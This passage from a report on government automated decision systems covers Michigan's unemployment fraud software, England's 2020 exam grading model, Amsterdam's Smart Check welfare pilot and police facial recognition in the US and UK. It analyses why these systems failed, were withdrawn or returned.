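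Courts and legislators made the change harder to reverse. In January 2017, federal judge Robert Cleland ordered the state to stop collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed each one, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The settlement that followed, in *Zynda*, required the agency to send fraud findings by post as well as email, match wages to particular weeks, and postpone collection during appeals. The agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that it already did much of this.

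Michigan then banned fraud findings based solely on a computer-detected mismatch. Other laws, passed in 2017, cut the penalties sharply, delayed interest and sent part of the penalty income to the fund that pays benefits. Few of the governments in these cases dealt so directly with the money that errors could bring in. In 2018, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency opened 4,506 fraud investigations and imposed only $36,756 in penalties, according to its *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023).

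### Who paid for the mistakes

The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Bauserman's class action took almost nine years. The Court of Appeals first ruled that the claimants had sued too late, and the Supreme Court partly reversed that in 2019. In July 2022 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of their constitutional rights. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an older test for such claims and refused damages under it. The agency agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, a minority of those wrongly accused, and averaged roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

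Individual officials fared better. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, moved to "special projects" in January 2017. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Lawson had earlier refused to dismiss the claim against FAST and CSG. FAST said it had only coded what the agency ordered, but he replied that following orders did not excuse a contractor with many reasons to question them.

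### The pandemic: paying the wrong people

MiDAS was still the agency's main system when the pandemic closed workplaces in March 2020. At the peak, the agency received 77 times its usual number of weekly claims. Politicians who had once heard from constituents accused of fraud now wanted the agency to pay people fast.

On 28 March the agency moved its entire investigations division to other work, leaving it without one until 22 May. A programmer's change also put two automated steps in the wrong order, so from 5 April to 19 May a claimant could receive a first payment before Fraud Manager, the program that screened new claims, had checked the claim. Consultants later estimated that $2.7–2.8 billion went to likely imposters, nearly all of it in the first 90 days. The wider estimate in InsuranceNewsNet's *Up to $8.51B in Michigan jobless benefits lost to fraudsters* appears to also include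 people who misrepresented their own circumstances.

The agency also made the opposite mistake. Bridge Michigan reported that it approved hundreds of thousands of residents for benefits and then told them they had been overpaid and might have to repay the money. The agency eventually waived more than $555 million of these debts. An injunction in one lawsuit required it to halt collections affecting more than 1.8 million claimants.

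The losses to imposters are good evidence that Michigan needed some automated checks. No staff could have read 77 times the normal number of claims, and the worst fraud happened while the screening was not working. But Fraud Manager flagged new claims for review before the state paid them. Restoring that kind of software did not require restoring the kind that made the automatic findings of guilt in 2013–15, which came after people had been paid, sometimes years later.

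In December 2021, six years after the agency switched off an earlier automated fraud function, Governor Gretchen Whitmer restored only the screening. She ordered the agency to use Fraud Manager or similar technology consistently and not to suspend it without approval from the head of its parent department. The agency also began checking claims against more government databases. By late 2023, it had opened 30,938 investigations and imposed $12.5 million in penalties that year.

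The auditors reported that the state may have missed another $840 million in penalties over 20 months, partly because the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The agency partly agreed, and said that MiDAS could not impose the penalties on most pandemic claims. Michigan's auditors had criticised the agency for leniency before MiDAS, and they did so again eight years after the false accusations ended.

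### The replacement

The agency blamed many of its pandemic troubles on MiDAS, which was slow to change and depended on the vendor for changes. In November 2022 it chose the consulting company Deloitte to build a new system. The contract, signed in April 2023, was worth an estimated $78 million over ten years (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). Deloitte's product, uFACTS, would connect to other databases to identify fraudulent claims. The agency had earlier promised a "robust and comprehensive fraud detection program". Julia Dale, who signed off on the project, was the agency's 11th director in as many years, so she was not defending a system she had chosen.

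Organised labour supported the plan. Ron Bieber, president of the state's main union federation, hoped that the new system would "help right the wrongs of the past". The lawyers for MiDAS's victims wanted more than a new system and called for a law requiring public review of automated systems.

The agency expected to finish the new system, which it renamed MiUI, in 2025 but took until late 2026. Technical problems delayed the launch of the part for employers' taxes from December 2025 to February 2026. The part for benefits, planned for the summer, launched on 9 November, after the agency closed its offices, website and phone lines for a week to transfer its records. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the old online portal is permanently offline and that the agency credits MiUI with "robust anti-fraud capabilities". Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new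 unemployment system* (2026) reports that state officials said they wanted to automate routine work so that staff could attend to complex claims.

In MiUI's first weeks, some people received notices that they were late, because of the shutdown and because the new system requires claimants to confirm their eligibility weekly instead of every two weeks. The agency asked them to answer a fact-finding questionnaire promptly. In 2014, failing to answer would have led to a fraud finding. This time the agency promised to review each case individually and expected to excuse most of the delays. The ban on fraud findings based only on a computer mismatch applies to any software the agency uses, so it also covers MiUI, which replaces MiDAS. It is too early to know how often MiUI's fraud checks are wrong.

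Lawson's opinion covers FAST's and CSG's work in Michigan but not their later sales, so it cannot show whether the failure lost either company customers. FAST had adapted GenTax, a ready-made package, for Michigan, so the harmful part was mostly the agency's logic trees, which another customer need not copy. Deloitte already supported unemployment systems in 15 states, including California and Florida, when Michigan hired it. It also runs the software that decides who in Michigan qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In July 2026, four months before Deloitte's unemployment system for Michigan went live, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* that this software had wrongly refused coverage to disabled people.

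## Two systems that were withdrawn: exam grading in England and welfare screening in Amsterdam

Robodebt ran for more than four years, and MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for almost two. Two other institutions returned the work to people much sooner. England's exam regulator dropped its grading model four days after students received their A-level results, and Amsterdam ended a welfare-screening model after a pilot of a few months.

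### How the English model set grades

Pupils in England usually take GCSE exams at 16, and those applying to university often take A-levels at 18. In March 2020 the government closed schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled that summer's exams. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, wanted calculated grades that followed the same pattern as in other years. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to submit the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject and the pupil's rank in the class.

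Ofqual didn't want to issue the teachers' grades unchanged. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that doing so would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest at A-level, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter ones.

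The model therefore predicted how many pupils in each school would get each grade. For a given subject and grade, the formula was

P = c + r(q − p)

- c is the share of the school's pupils in recent years who got that grade or better.
- p is the share that national patterns would have predicted for those earlier pupils, given their results at a younger age.
- q is the same prediction for this year's pupils.
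- r is the share of pupils whose earlier results were on record, taking the lower figure of this year's group and the past ones.

Exam boards then assigned the predicted grades in the order of the school's ranking of its pupils. Finally, they adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

In an invented school, 60 pupils took an A-level subject over three years. All had GCSE results just below the national median, and none got an A or A*. In an example table that Ofqual published, 3.8% of pupils with such GCSEs got at least an A. This year the school has 20 pupils in the subject. Nineteen have GCSE results like those of the earlier pupils, but one has results in the top tenth of the country. In that group, 78.6% get at least an A and 36.1% get an A*. Every pupil's GCSE results are on record, so r is 1.

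For an A or better, q is (19 × 3.8% + 78.6%) / 20, or about 7.5%, so P is 0 + 7.5% − 3.8% = 3.7%. That is about three-quarters of a pupil, which rounds up to one, so the top-ranked pupil gets an A. The same calculation for an A* gives 1.8%, about a third of a pupil, which rounds down to none. This pupil could not get an A*, even if the teachers were sure the pupil would earn one, unless the national adjustment moved the boundary far enough.

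A pupil who had average GCSEs and then excelled would have done worse. If this year's group had the same GCSE record as earlier ones, the school's past results alone would set the grades, and the best grade at this school would be a B. Ofqual had also decided in May that the model would not allow for a school's improvement over time, because it thought allowing for improvement risked unfairness.

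### Small classes and the test of accuracy

A school's past results are poor evidence about a class of four, so Ofqual gave its model less weight for small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in the current class and the number of earlier pupils, which stays close to the smaller number. Below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade the school received. In between, the exam boards blended the two. A class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the model had 70% of the weight and the teachers' grades had 30%.

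Because teachers' grades were generous, this rule favoured pupils in small classes. Ofqual foresaw this and accepted it, since the alternative was to mark down pupils in larger classes to compensate. Exam boards lowered 33.8% of teachers' A-level grades at fee-paying independent schools and 45.6% at further education colleges, according to the House of Commons Library's *Coronavirus* (2022). The small-class rule probably explains part of that gap, but differences in how generous the teachers had been may also explain part of it.

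Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, for which it knew the real grades. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real grade in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual considered this comparable to the reliability of ordinary marking. But the comparison assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. A difference of one grade can also decide whether a student gets a university place.

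### From results day to reversal

England had a warning from Scotland, which published its results on 4 August after a similar process had lowered 124,564 of them. A week later the Scottish government restored the teachers' grades. Williamson still called the English system "fair and robust" on 12 August, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *How the A-level and GCSE exam grading fiasco led to record results* (2020).

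The next day, A-level students learned that the exam boards had lowered 39.1% of the grades their teachers had given them, about 280,800, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. National results were still slightly better than in 2019. The anger came from students who had done well in class but lost a university place, and who could see that their school's past results had counted against them.

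Students organised within days, and some had started earlier. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from west London whose own results were good, had launched a petition that more than 250,000 people signed, according to Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law. On 14 August his lawyers wrote to the government arguing that the grading was unlawful. On 15 August hundreds of students protested in central London, and Williamson told *The Times* there would be no U-turn. On 17 August he and Ofqual abandoned the model.

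The government reversed its decision before any court had ruled, so the evidence of failure is the regulator's own admission. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised for the "real anguish" it had caused. BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports that he told MPs in September that Ofqual had advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams or delay them. In a letter to MPs, quoted in Civil Service World's *It's unlikely we could ever have delivered this policy successfully*, he wrote that people had not trusted the approach even though it worked as Ofqual intended. Unlike Robodebt, which applied a rule with no basis in law, Ofqual's model did roughly what ministers had asked for, but the public rejected the result.

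The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that all four UK exam bodies had acted with integrity. But they had not published their full methods in advance, and had hardly checked individual results before releasing them because they expected appeals to catch anomalies. The review also found that a key cause of the public anger was the belief that poorer students had lost out, although the regulators' analyses showed that the gaps between groups had not widened.

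### The cost of going back to teachers' grades

Students received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from 27.6% on the first results day to 38.1%. Compared with 2019, the share of grades that were A* rose by 11.3 percentage points at independent schools and by 4.0 at further education colleges. The share at C or above rose more at the colleges, by 16.3 points against 8.6 at independent schools. Ofqual later concluded that the final grades had not systematically disadvantaged any group, but that the model's grades would have been closer to the usual pattern.

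In 2021 ministers cancelled exams again and Williamson promised to put "our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". Exams returned in 2022, with grades still more generous than before the pandemic. England stopped using schools' past results to grade pupils who had sat no exam, but it kept an older statistical method, used in ordinary years, in which exam boards predict the results of the whole national year group to help set grade boundaries.

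Ireland is still undoing its own emergency grading more than six years later. It calculated grades in 2020 and let students choose between exams and teachers' grades in 2021. Results rose, and in later years the authorities raised everyone's marks so that new school-leavers would not lose out to older applicants with inflated grades. Wilson (2026), in *Leaving Cert*, reports that the increase began at 7%, was 5.8% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, and will end in 2028. According to The Irish Times (2026), 20,527 of the 2026 college applicants had sat their exams in an earlier year. Ireland's decisions caused this, not England's reversal, but they show why the effects of generous grading are hard to confine to one year. Each year group competes with the one before, so a sudden return to normal grading penalises the next group.

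### What Amsterdam's Smart Check predicted

Amsterdam already knew that risk models could go wrong when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. It had used and then dropped a fraud scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The childcare benefits scandal was becoming a national crisis while the team worked.

The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on its own data, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

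When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker normally decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's decision. It estimated how likely an application was to deserve investigation, using 15 facts such as the applicant's assets, income, past benefits and number of addresses. It used an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up, so staff could see which facts had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

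The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that investigators had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively.

### Safeguards and bias tests

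The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It carried out privacy and human rights assessments, paid the consultancy Deloitte for advice, and published a description in the national algorithm register. Staff would check each flagged application before a full investigation, and another employee would make the final decision.

The Participation Council, 15 welfare recipients and advocates who advise the city, persuaded the team to use fewer facts about applicants and to stop using age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

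It then tested the model on a year of real applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and asked experts to recheck the ones it flagged. The results for the first version, per 100 applicants, were roughly these:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% |

Whether the model was biased against foreigners depends on the measure. Foreigners were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on foreigners were also more often correct. When the true rate of errors in applications differs between groups, no adjustment can equalise all such measures at once. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations fairly.

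On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The team reweighted the training cases so that the model learned less from non-Western applicants whose files had problems and more from those whose files were in order. The gap between nationalities almost vanished, though the model became less fair to parents. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

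Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of, for example, migrant women. He thought the whole idea was wrong, however well the city tested it.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than foreigners.

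Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low because it had trained the model on data in which problem cases were far too common. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance could account for some of it. If the model wrongly flagged 200 people, an assumed figure, from equally large groups of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 110 women and 90 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

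The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The joint investigation describes a human review alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports' technical account describes the model as fully replacing the caseworkers' screening. If the technical account is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier record.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project had cost roughly €535,000.

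### Why these two were stopped

| | England | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Hundreds of thousands of lowered grades, published on one day | Differences that the city found in its own data |
| People affected | Students with a shared results day, a petition and lawyers | Applicants handled one by one, with an advisory council |
| Fallback | Teachers' grades, already collected | Caseworkers |
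| Built around the system | One summer's results | A pilot |
| Power to stop it | Education secretary and Ofqual | One city official |

England withdrew its model quickly because of public pressure. Williamson had defended the model two days earlier, and GCSE results were due on 20 August, so waiting would have affected a second, younger group of students. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, received their letters over years and could rarely see the mistake. But mass protest isn't necessary to end a system, since Amsterdam stopped its own without one.

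Both institutions could also stop using their systems with little difficulty. Ofqual had every teacher's grade on file and could issue them within days, and much of the resulting burden fell on universities and later students. Amsterdam's caseworkers knew how to do the screening themselves, and the pilot had cast doubt on the expected savings. Australia also had a fallback, but using it would have consumed much of Robodebt's savings, so a fallback seems to help most when the institution can afford to use it. Michigan could similarly return fraud decisions to its examiners but could not easily give up MiDAS itself.

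Earlier scandals probably mattered in Amsterdam as well. After the childcare affair, Groot Wassink would have had to defend any sign of discrimination, and the city required evidence that the model was fair before continuing, which the Dutch tax authority had not done in 2013. The pilot also gave the city a natural moment to decide whether to go on, whereas an agency already running a system has to choose to interrupt it. Two cases, both of them new systems, are too few to show how much each of these advantages contributed.

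### What Amsterdam did next

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision", because the city had measured the human bias and then left it in place. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

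Amsterdam still automates other parts of its support for people on low incomes. One tool fetches welfare recipients' income data so that they no longer have to send in paper declarations and payslips, according to the Algorithm Register's *Support income settlement assistance (OIB)*. The city was already piloting this tool in 2021, so it wasn't a response to Smart Check's failure. Since July 2025, another tool has identified which requests for municipal tax relief qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

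These tools check whether people are entitled to support, whereas Smart Check looked for errors. A mistake by one of these tools can still cost someone money, but it doesn't send an investigator to their home. De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The tax relief tool doesn't do that, because it only examines requests people have already made.

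## Facial recognition in policing: wrongful arrests, bans and return

England and Amsterdam have not brought back the systems they withdrew. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in December 2020 but allowed it again 19 months later. A police force that gives up face searches can often still get them from a state or federal agency or a private organisation, so resuming them is far easier than rebuilding a cancelled system.

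### How a face search leads to an arrest

Most police searches begin with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a shop's security camera:

1. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, which should come out similar for two pictures of the same person.
2. It compares that list with the lists for every photo in a database, such as driving licences or past arrests, and scores the similarity.
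3. It returns the highest-scoring photos as candidates.
4. An analyst decides whether any candidate looks right and, if so, gives the name to a detective as a lead.

The software can produce candidates even when the culprit isn't in the database. A larger database is also more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the culprit.

Detectives in Detroit tested such leads by showing a witness a line-up that included the candidate's photo. But the software had picked the candidate for resembling the culprit, so a witness who chose the same face might only be confirming the resemblance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the candidate has a 20% chance of being the culprit and that a witness would pick out the real culprit 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 67%. If the witness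 would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 25%, so a detective who treats this identification like the first will be far too confident in it.

### Detroit: wrongful arrests and a settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that the software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to security video from 2018. His was the first case of this kind to become widely known. Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), claiming that a detective had misled the judge who issued the warrant by leaving facts out of the application (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Evidence in the lawsuit showed that the department had no policy on facial recognition when it ran the search and had not trained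 officers in the risks.

Two more Detroiters, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, sued in 2020 and 2023 over wrong matches. Detroit's police department had meanwhile adopted a policy that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest, but according to Metro Times, wrongful arrests continued under it. The ACLU of Maryland listed six American lawsuits over such arrests and argued that in most of the known cases, police had been warned not to rely on the match alone. A detective could obey that warning by adding a line-up, though this second piece of evidence provided very little new information.

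In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures. The new rules, which the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out, deal directly with the line-up problem:

- Detectives need independent evidence against a candidate before they can hold a line-up.
- A match and a line-up identification together are not enough for a warrant. The detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.
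- The line-up can't include the photo that the software found. Witnesses see one photo at a time, don't hear about the match, and state how confident they are.
- Analysts must record the quality of the picture and how many other photos of the candidate the software failed to return. If the database holds six photos of someone and only one came up, the match is probably weak.
- Prosecutors must receive these records if they charge anyone, so defence lawyers may see them too.

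The department also had to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used a match to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028, and during that time the department can't weaken the rules.

The new policy was a more careful repair than the 2017 changes to Robodebt, which kept the faulty calculation. The police chief called the policy a national model, but the ACLU still considered any police use of the technology deeply problematic. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that Williams and the ACLU had won only some of what they wanted. The rules' effect also depends on detectives following them, and a person wrongly arrested may never learn that software first suggested their name.

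### New Orleans: from ban to private cameras

New Orleans officials denied for years that their police used facial recognition. In late 2020 the local news site The Lens revealed that detectives had been sending pictures to the FBI and the Louisiana State Police, which ran the searches. The police chief said he had not known. A month later the city council voted 6–1 to ban facial recognition and predictive policing software, as The Lens reported in *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance*. Because the press had exposed secret use rather than a wrongful arrest, the council was reacting as much to the deception as to the technology.

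The council had dropped much of the original proposal, including approval, oversight and reporting rules that would have covered the city's entire surveillance network. The ban was therefore strict about a few products but left the council with few ways to find out what officers were doing.

Mayor LaToya Cantrell later asked the council to reverse the ban. In May 2022, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, urged the council to refuse (EPIC, 2022). The council passed a new ordinance that July, and the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022) quotes her calling the technology a "force multiplying tool". The ordinance partly repealed the ban, allowing police to run facial recognition searches in investigations, under conditions, but not to use the technology for surveillance.

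That same year, 2022, a private organisation began using live facial recognition, which the ordinance forbade the police to do. Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, collects video from more than 5,000 cameras, most on private property. Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that about 200 cameras could do this and that the watchlist held about 250 people. Some were wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde had chosen others himself.

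Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) explains that an app sent facial recognition alerts straight to officers' phones. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* links the alerts to at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they probably broke the 2022 ordinance. The Washington Post, whose reporters had been asking questions, revealed the arrangement in May.

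Kirkpatrick wanted the law changed. In July she told council members that live alerts had proved useful, citing the tracking of a prisoner who had escaped from the city's jail, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She also argued that a city can't protect privacy by leaving surveillance to a private business, and supported a city-run system. A council member proposed an ordinance to allow live alerts but withdrew it in August. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed more study, including a review of a new state law on immigration enforcement, Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported.

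The pause was also incomplete. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails, obtained by a privacy researcher, showing that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying such requests did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Lagarde told NPR that he also still sent police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said the arrangement looked like a "shell game" to avoid constitutional limits on official surveillance.

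By December 2025 Project NOLA had restored the police's remote access to its cameras, but Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that live facial recognition alerts remained off. As of 2026, the police may search for a face in an investigation, and the council has neither authorised live alerts nor passed a clearer ban on them. Project NOLA's network is private and continues to run regardless of the council's decisions.

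On 31 August 2026 the city's leaders also decided not to apply for a $300 million federal programme that pays for high-tech policing in return for help with priorities such as deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*). The mayor, Helena Moreno, had argued for the ban as a council member in 2020. Activists had objected mainly that federal agents would get information about immigrants, a concern that would remain even if the technology made no mistakes.

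### Elsewhere in the United States

Virginia went through a similar reversal. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature. A year later the legislature gave that permission for software that had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Legislators had used accuracy as an argument against the technology, so better test results gave them a reason to allow it.

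Poor performance also led to the earliest American withdrawal. Police in Tampa, Florida, set up live facial recognition in 2001. Stanley recounts that their logs showed many errors and no correct identifications of anyone in the police database, and that the department stopped using it. Apart from three small jurisdictions, he knows of no American city that had live facial recognition again until Project NOLA. A police department can easily give up a system that identifies nobody, but its reason for doing so disappears once the software works.

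Wrongful arrests have continued too. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident and held him for two days, although he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the suspect was about 5 feet 6. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, has seen seven such arrests in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. That count covers only the cases one organisation came across, though it is small for a force of that size. In November 2026 a city watchdog found gaps in the department's training, oversight and record keeping.

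Federal agencies may make local decisions about facial recognition matter less. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a Department of Homeland Security plan to give local police the technology that immigration agents use. Officers could then carry it even in a city that had never bought a system or had banned one, unless local law also covered borrowed tools, as the 2020 ban in New Orleans did.

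### PredPol: the product after its best-known customer left

PredPol was software that Los Angeles police had helped to develop. Like the Dutch police's CAS, it forecast where crime was most likely to happen next, using the type, place and time of past crimes. Campaigners argued that it kept sending officers back to the same Black and Latino neighbourhoods, because the police had recorded most crime there. In 2019 the department's inspector general could not establish that it reduced crime. The department dropped it in April 2020, and the chief cited its cost during the pandemic.

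The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and kept selling to other police forces. In 2023 SoundThinking, which had just changed its name from ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's engineers and technology. SoundThinking already sold software that helped police decide where to patrol.

Los Angeles withdrew one product, and the supplier lost a customer. A new name helped to separate the product from its reputation. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, note that dozens of American departments used PredPol and that only some abandoned it. The official reason for leaving probably mattered as well, because a finding that the forecasts were unlawful or useless would have warned every customer, whereas a budget cut in Los Angeles gave departments elsewhere no reason to cancel.

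### Live facial recognition in the United Kingdom

British police have gone much further with live facial recognition than American police. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Forces responded by writing more detailed policies. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which had begun operational use in 2020, scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

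In 2026 the Met won a court challenge to its own use. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* puts the total by then at more than 2,100 arrests. Its results, and those of a trial by the railway police, were these:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
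| Railway police trial in London | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row combines the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) with the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the railway figures come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The railway trial cost £320,000.

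The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In November the Met announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld scanners on the street, a trial that the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised. The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office also promises a specific law, independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

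Big Brother Watch wanted the Met to wait for that law. The government allowed the expansion while it consulted and drafted, so by the time Parliament votes, forces will have vans, cameras, trained staff and several thousand arrests to defend. That makes Parliament more likely to regulate the technology than to stop it. Regulation may still be the right outcome, since the public consultation found support for both the technology and stronger safeguards.

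### What better accuracy settles

The police have a good case on the benefits. They report arrests for rape, kidnap and domestic abuse, though an arrest total doesn't show how many of those people officers would have found anyway. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless it can keep up with criminals' technology. The Home Office points to a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area during the pilot, but the fall can't be credited to the cameras without a comparison with similar areas.

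Police also stress that a person makes the final decision. The Met said that none of the ten false alerts led to an arrest, which is plausible because an officer can check someone's identity within minutes. But the check comes after police have stopped an innocent person, who has to show who they are. It also works much less well for searches of stored photos, where a detective may not meet the matched person until the arrest.

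Ferguson, the New Orleans police chief in 2020, argued that people who recognise a face in a police appeal make the same mistakes as software. People do make these mistakes, but someone who phones in a name usually knows the person, whereas software can search millions of strangers for the closest lookalike.

The strongest evidence for the police is the low rate of false alerts, about three per million faces in the Met's figures. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The Met called the imbalance statistically insignificant on so small a sample. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. About 14% of Londoners are black. If half the passers-by were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and if 40% were, about one time in 80. The imbalance could arise even if the software were equally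 accurate on black faces. If black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, black passers-by have more chances to resemble somebody on it, and a better algorithm would reduce the number of false alerts without necessarily changing the racial imbalance among the people flagged.

Accuracy also does not affect who writes the watchlist, whether officers tell defendants about a match, or which other agencies can demand the data. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could protect people if the state or federal government took over a system the city had built. Better software strengthens the critics' objection to tracking, because a network that recognised people only half the time would be a poor way to follow someone across a city.

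## What collections of failed and cancelled systems show

The cases so far are all well known. Two research teams have collected larger numbers of systems, including many obscure ones. Their work helps explain how automated systems end, but it does not show how often a failure ends one.

### Sixty-one systems that public bodies stopped

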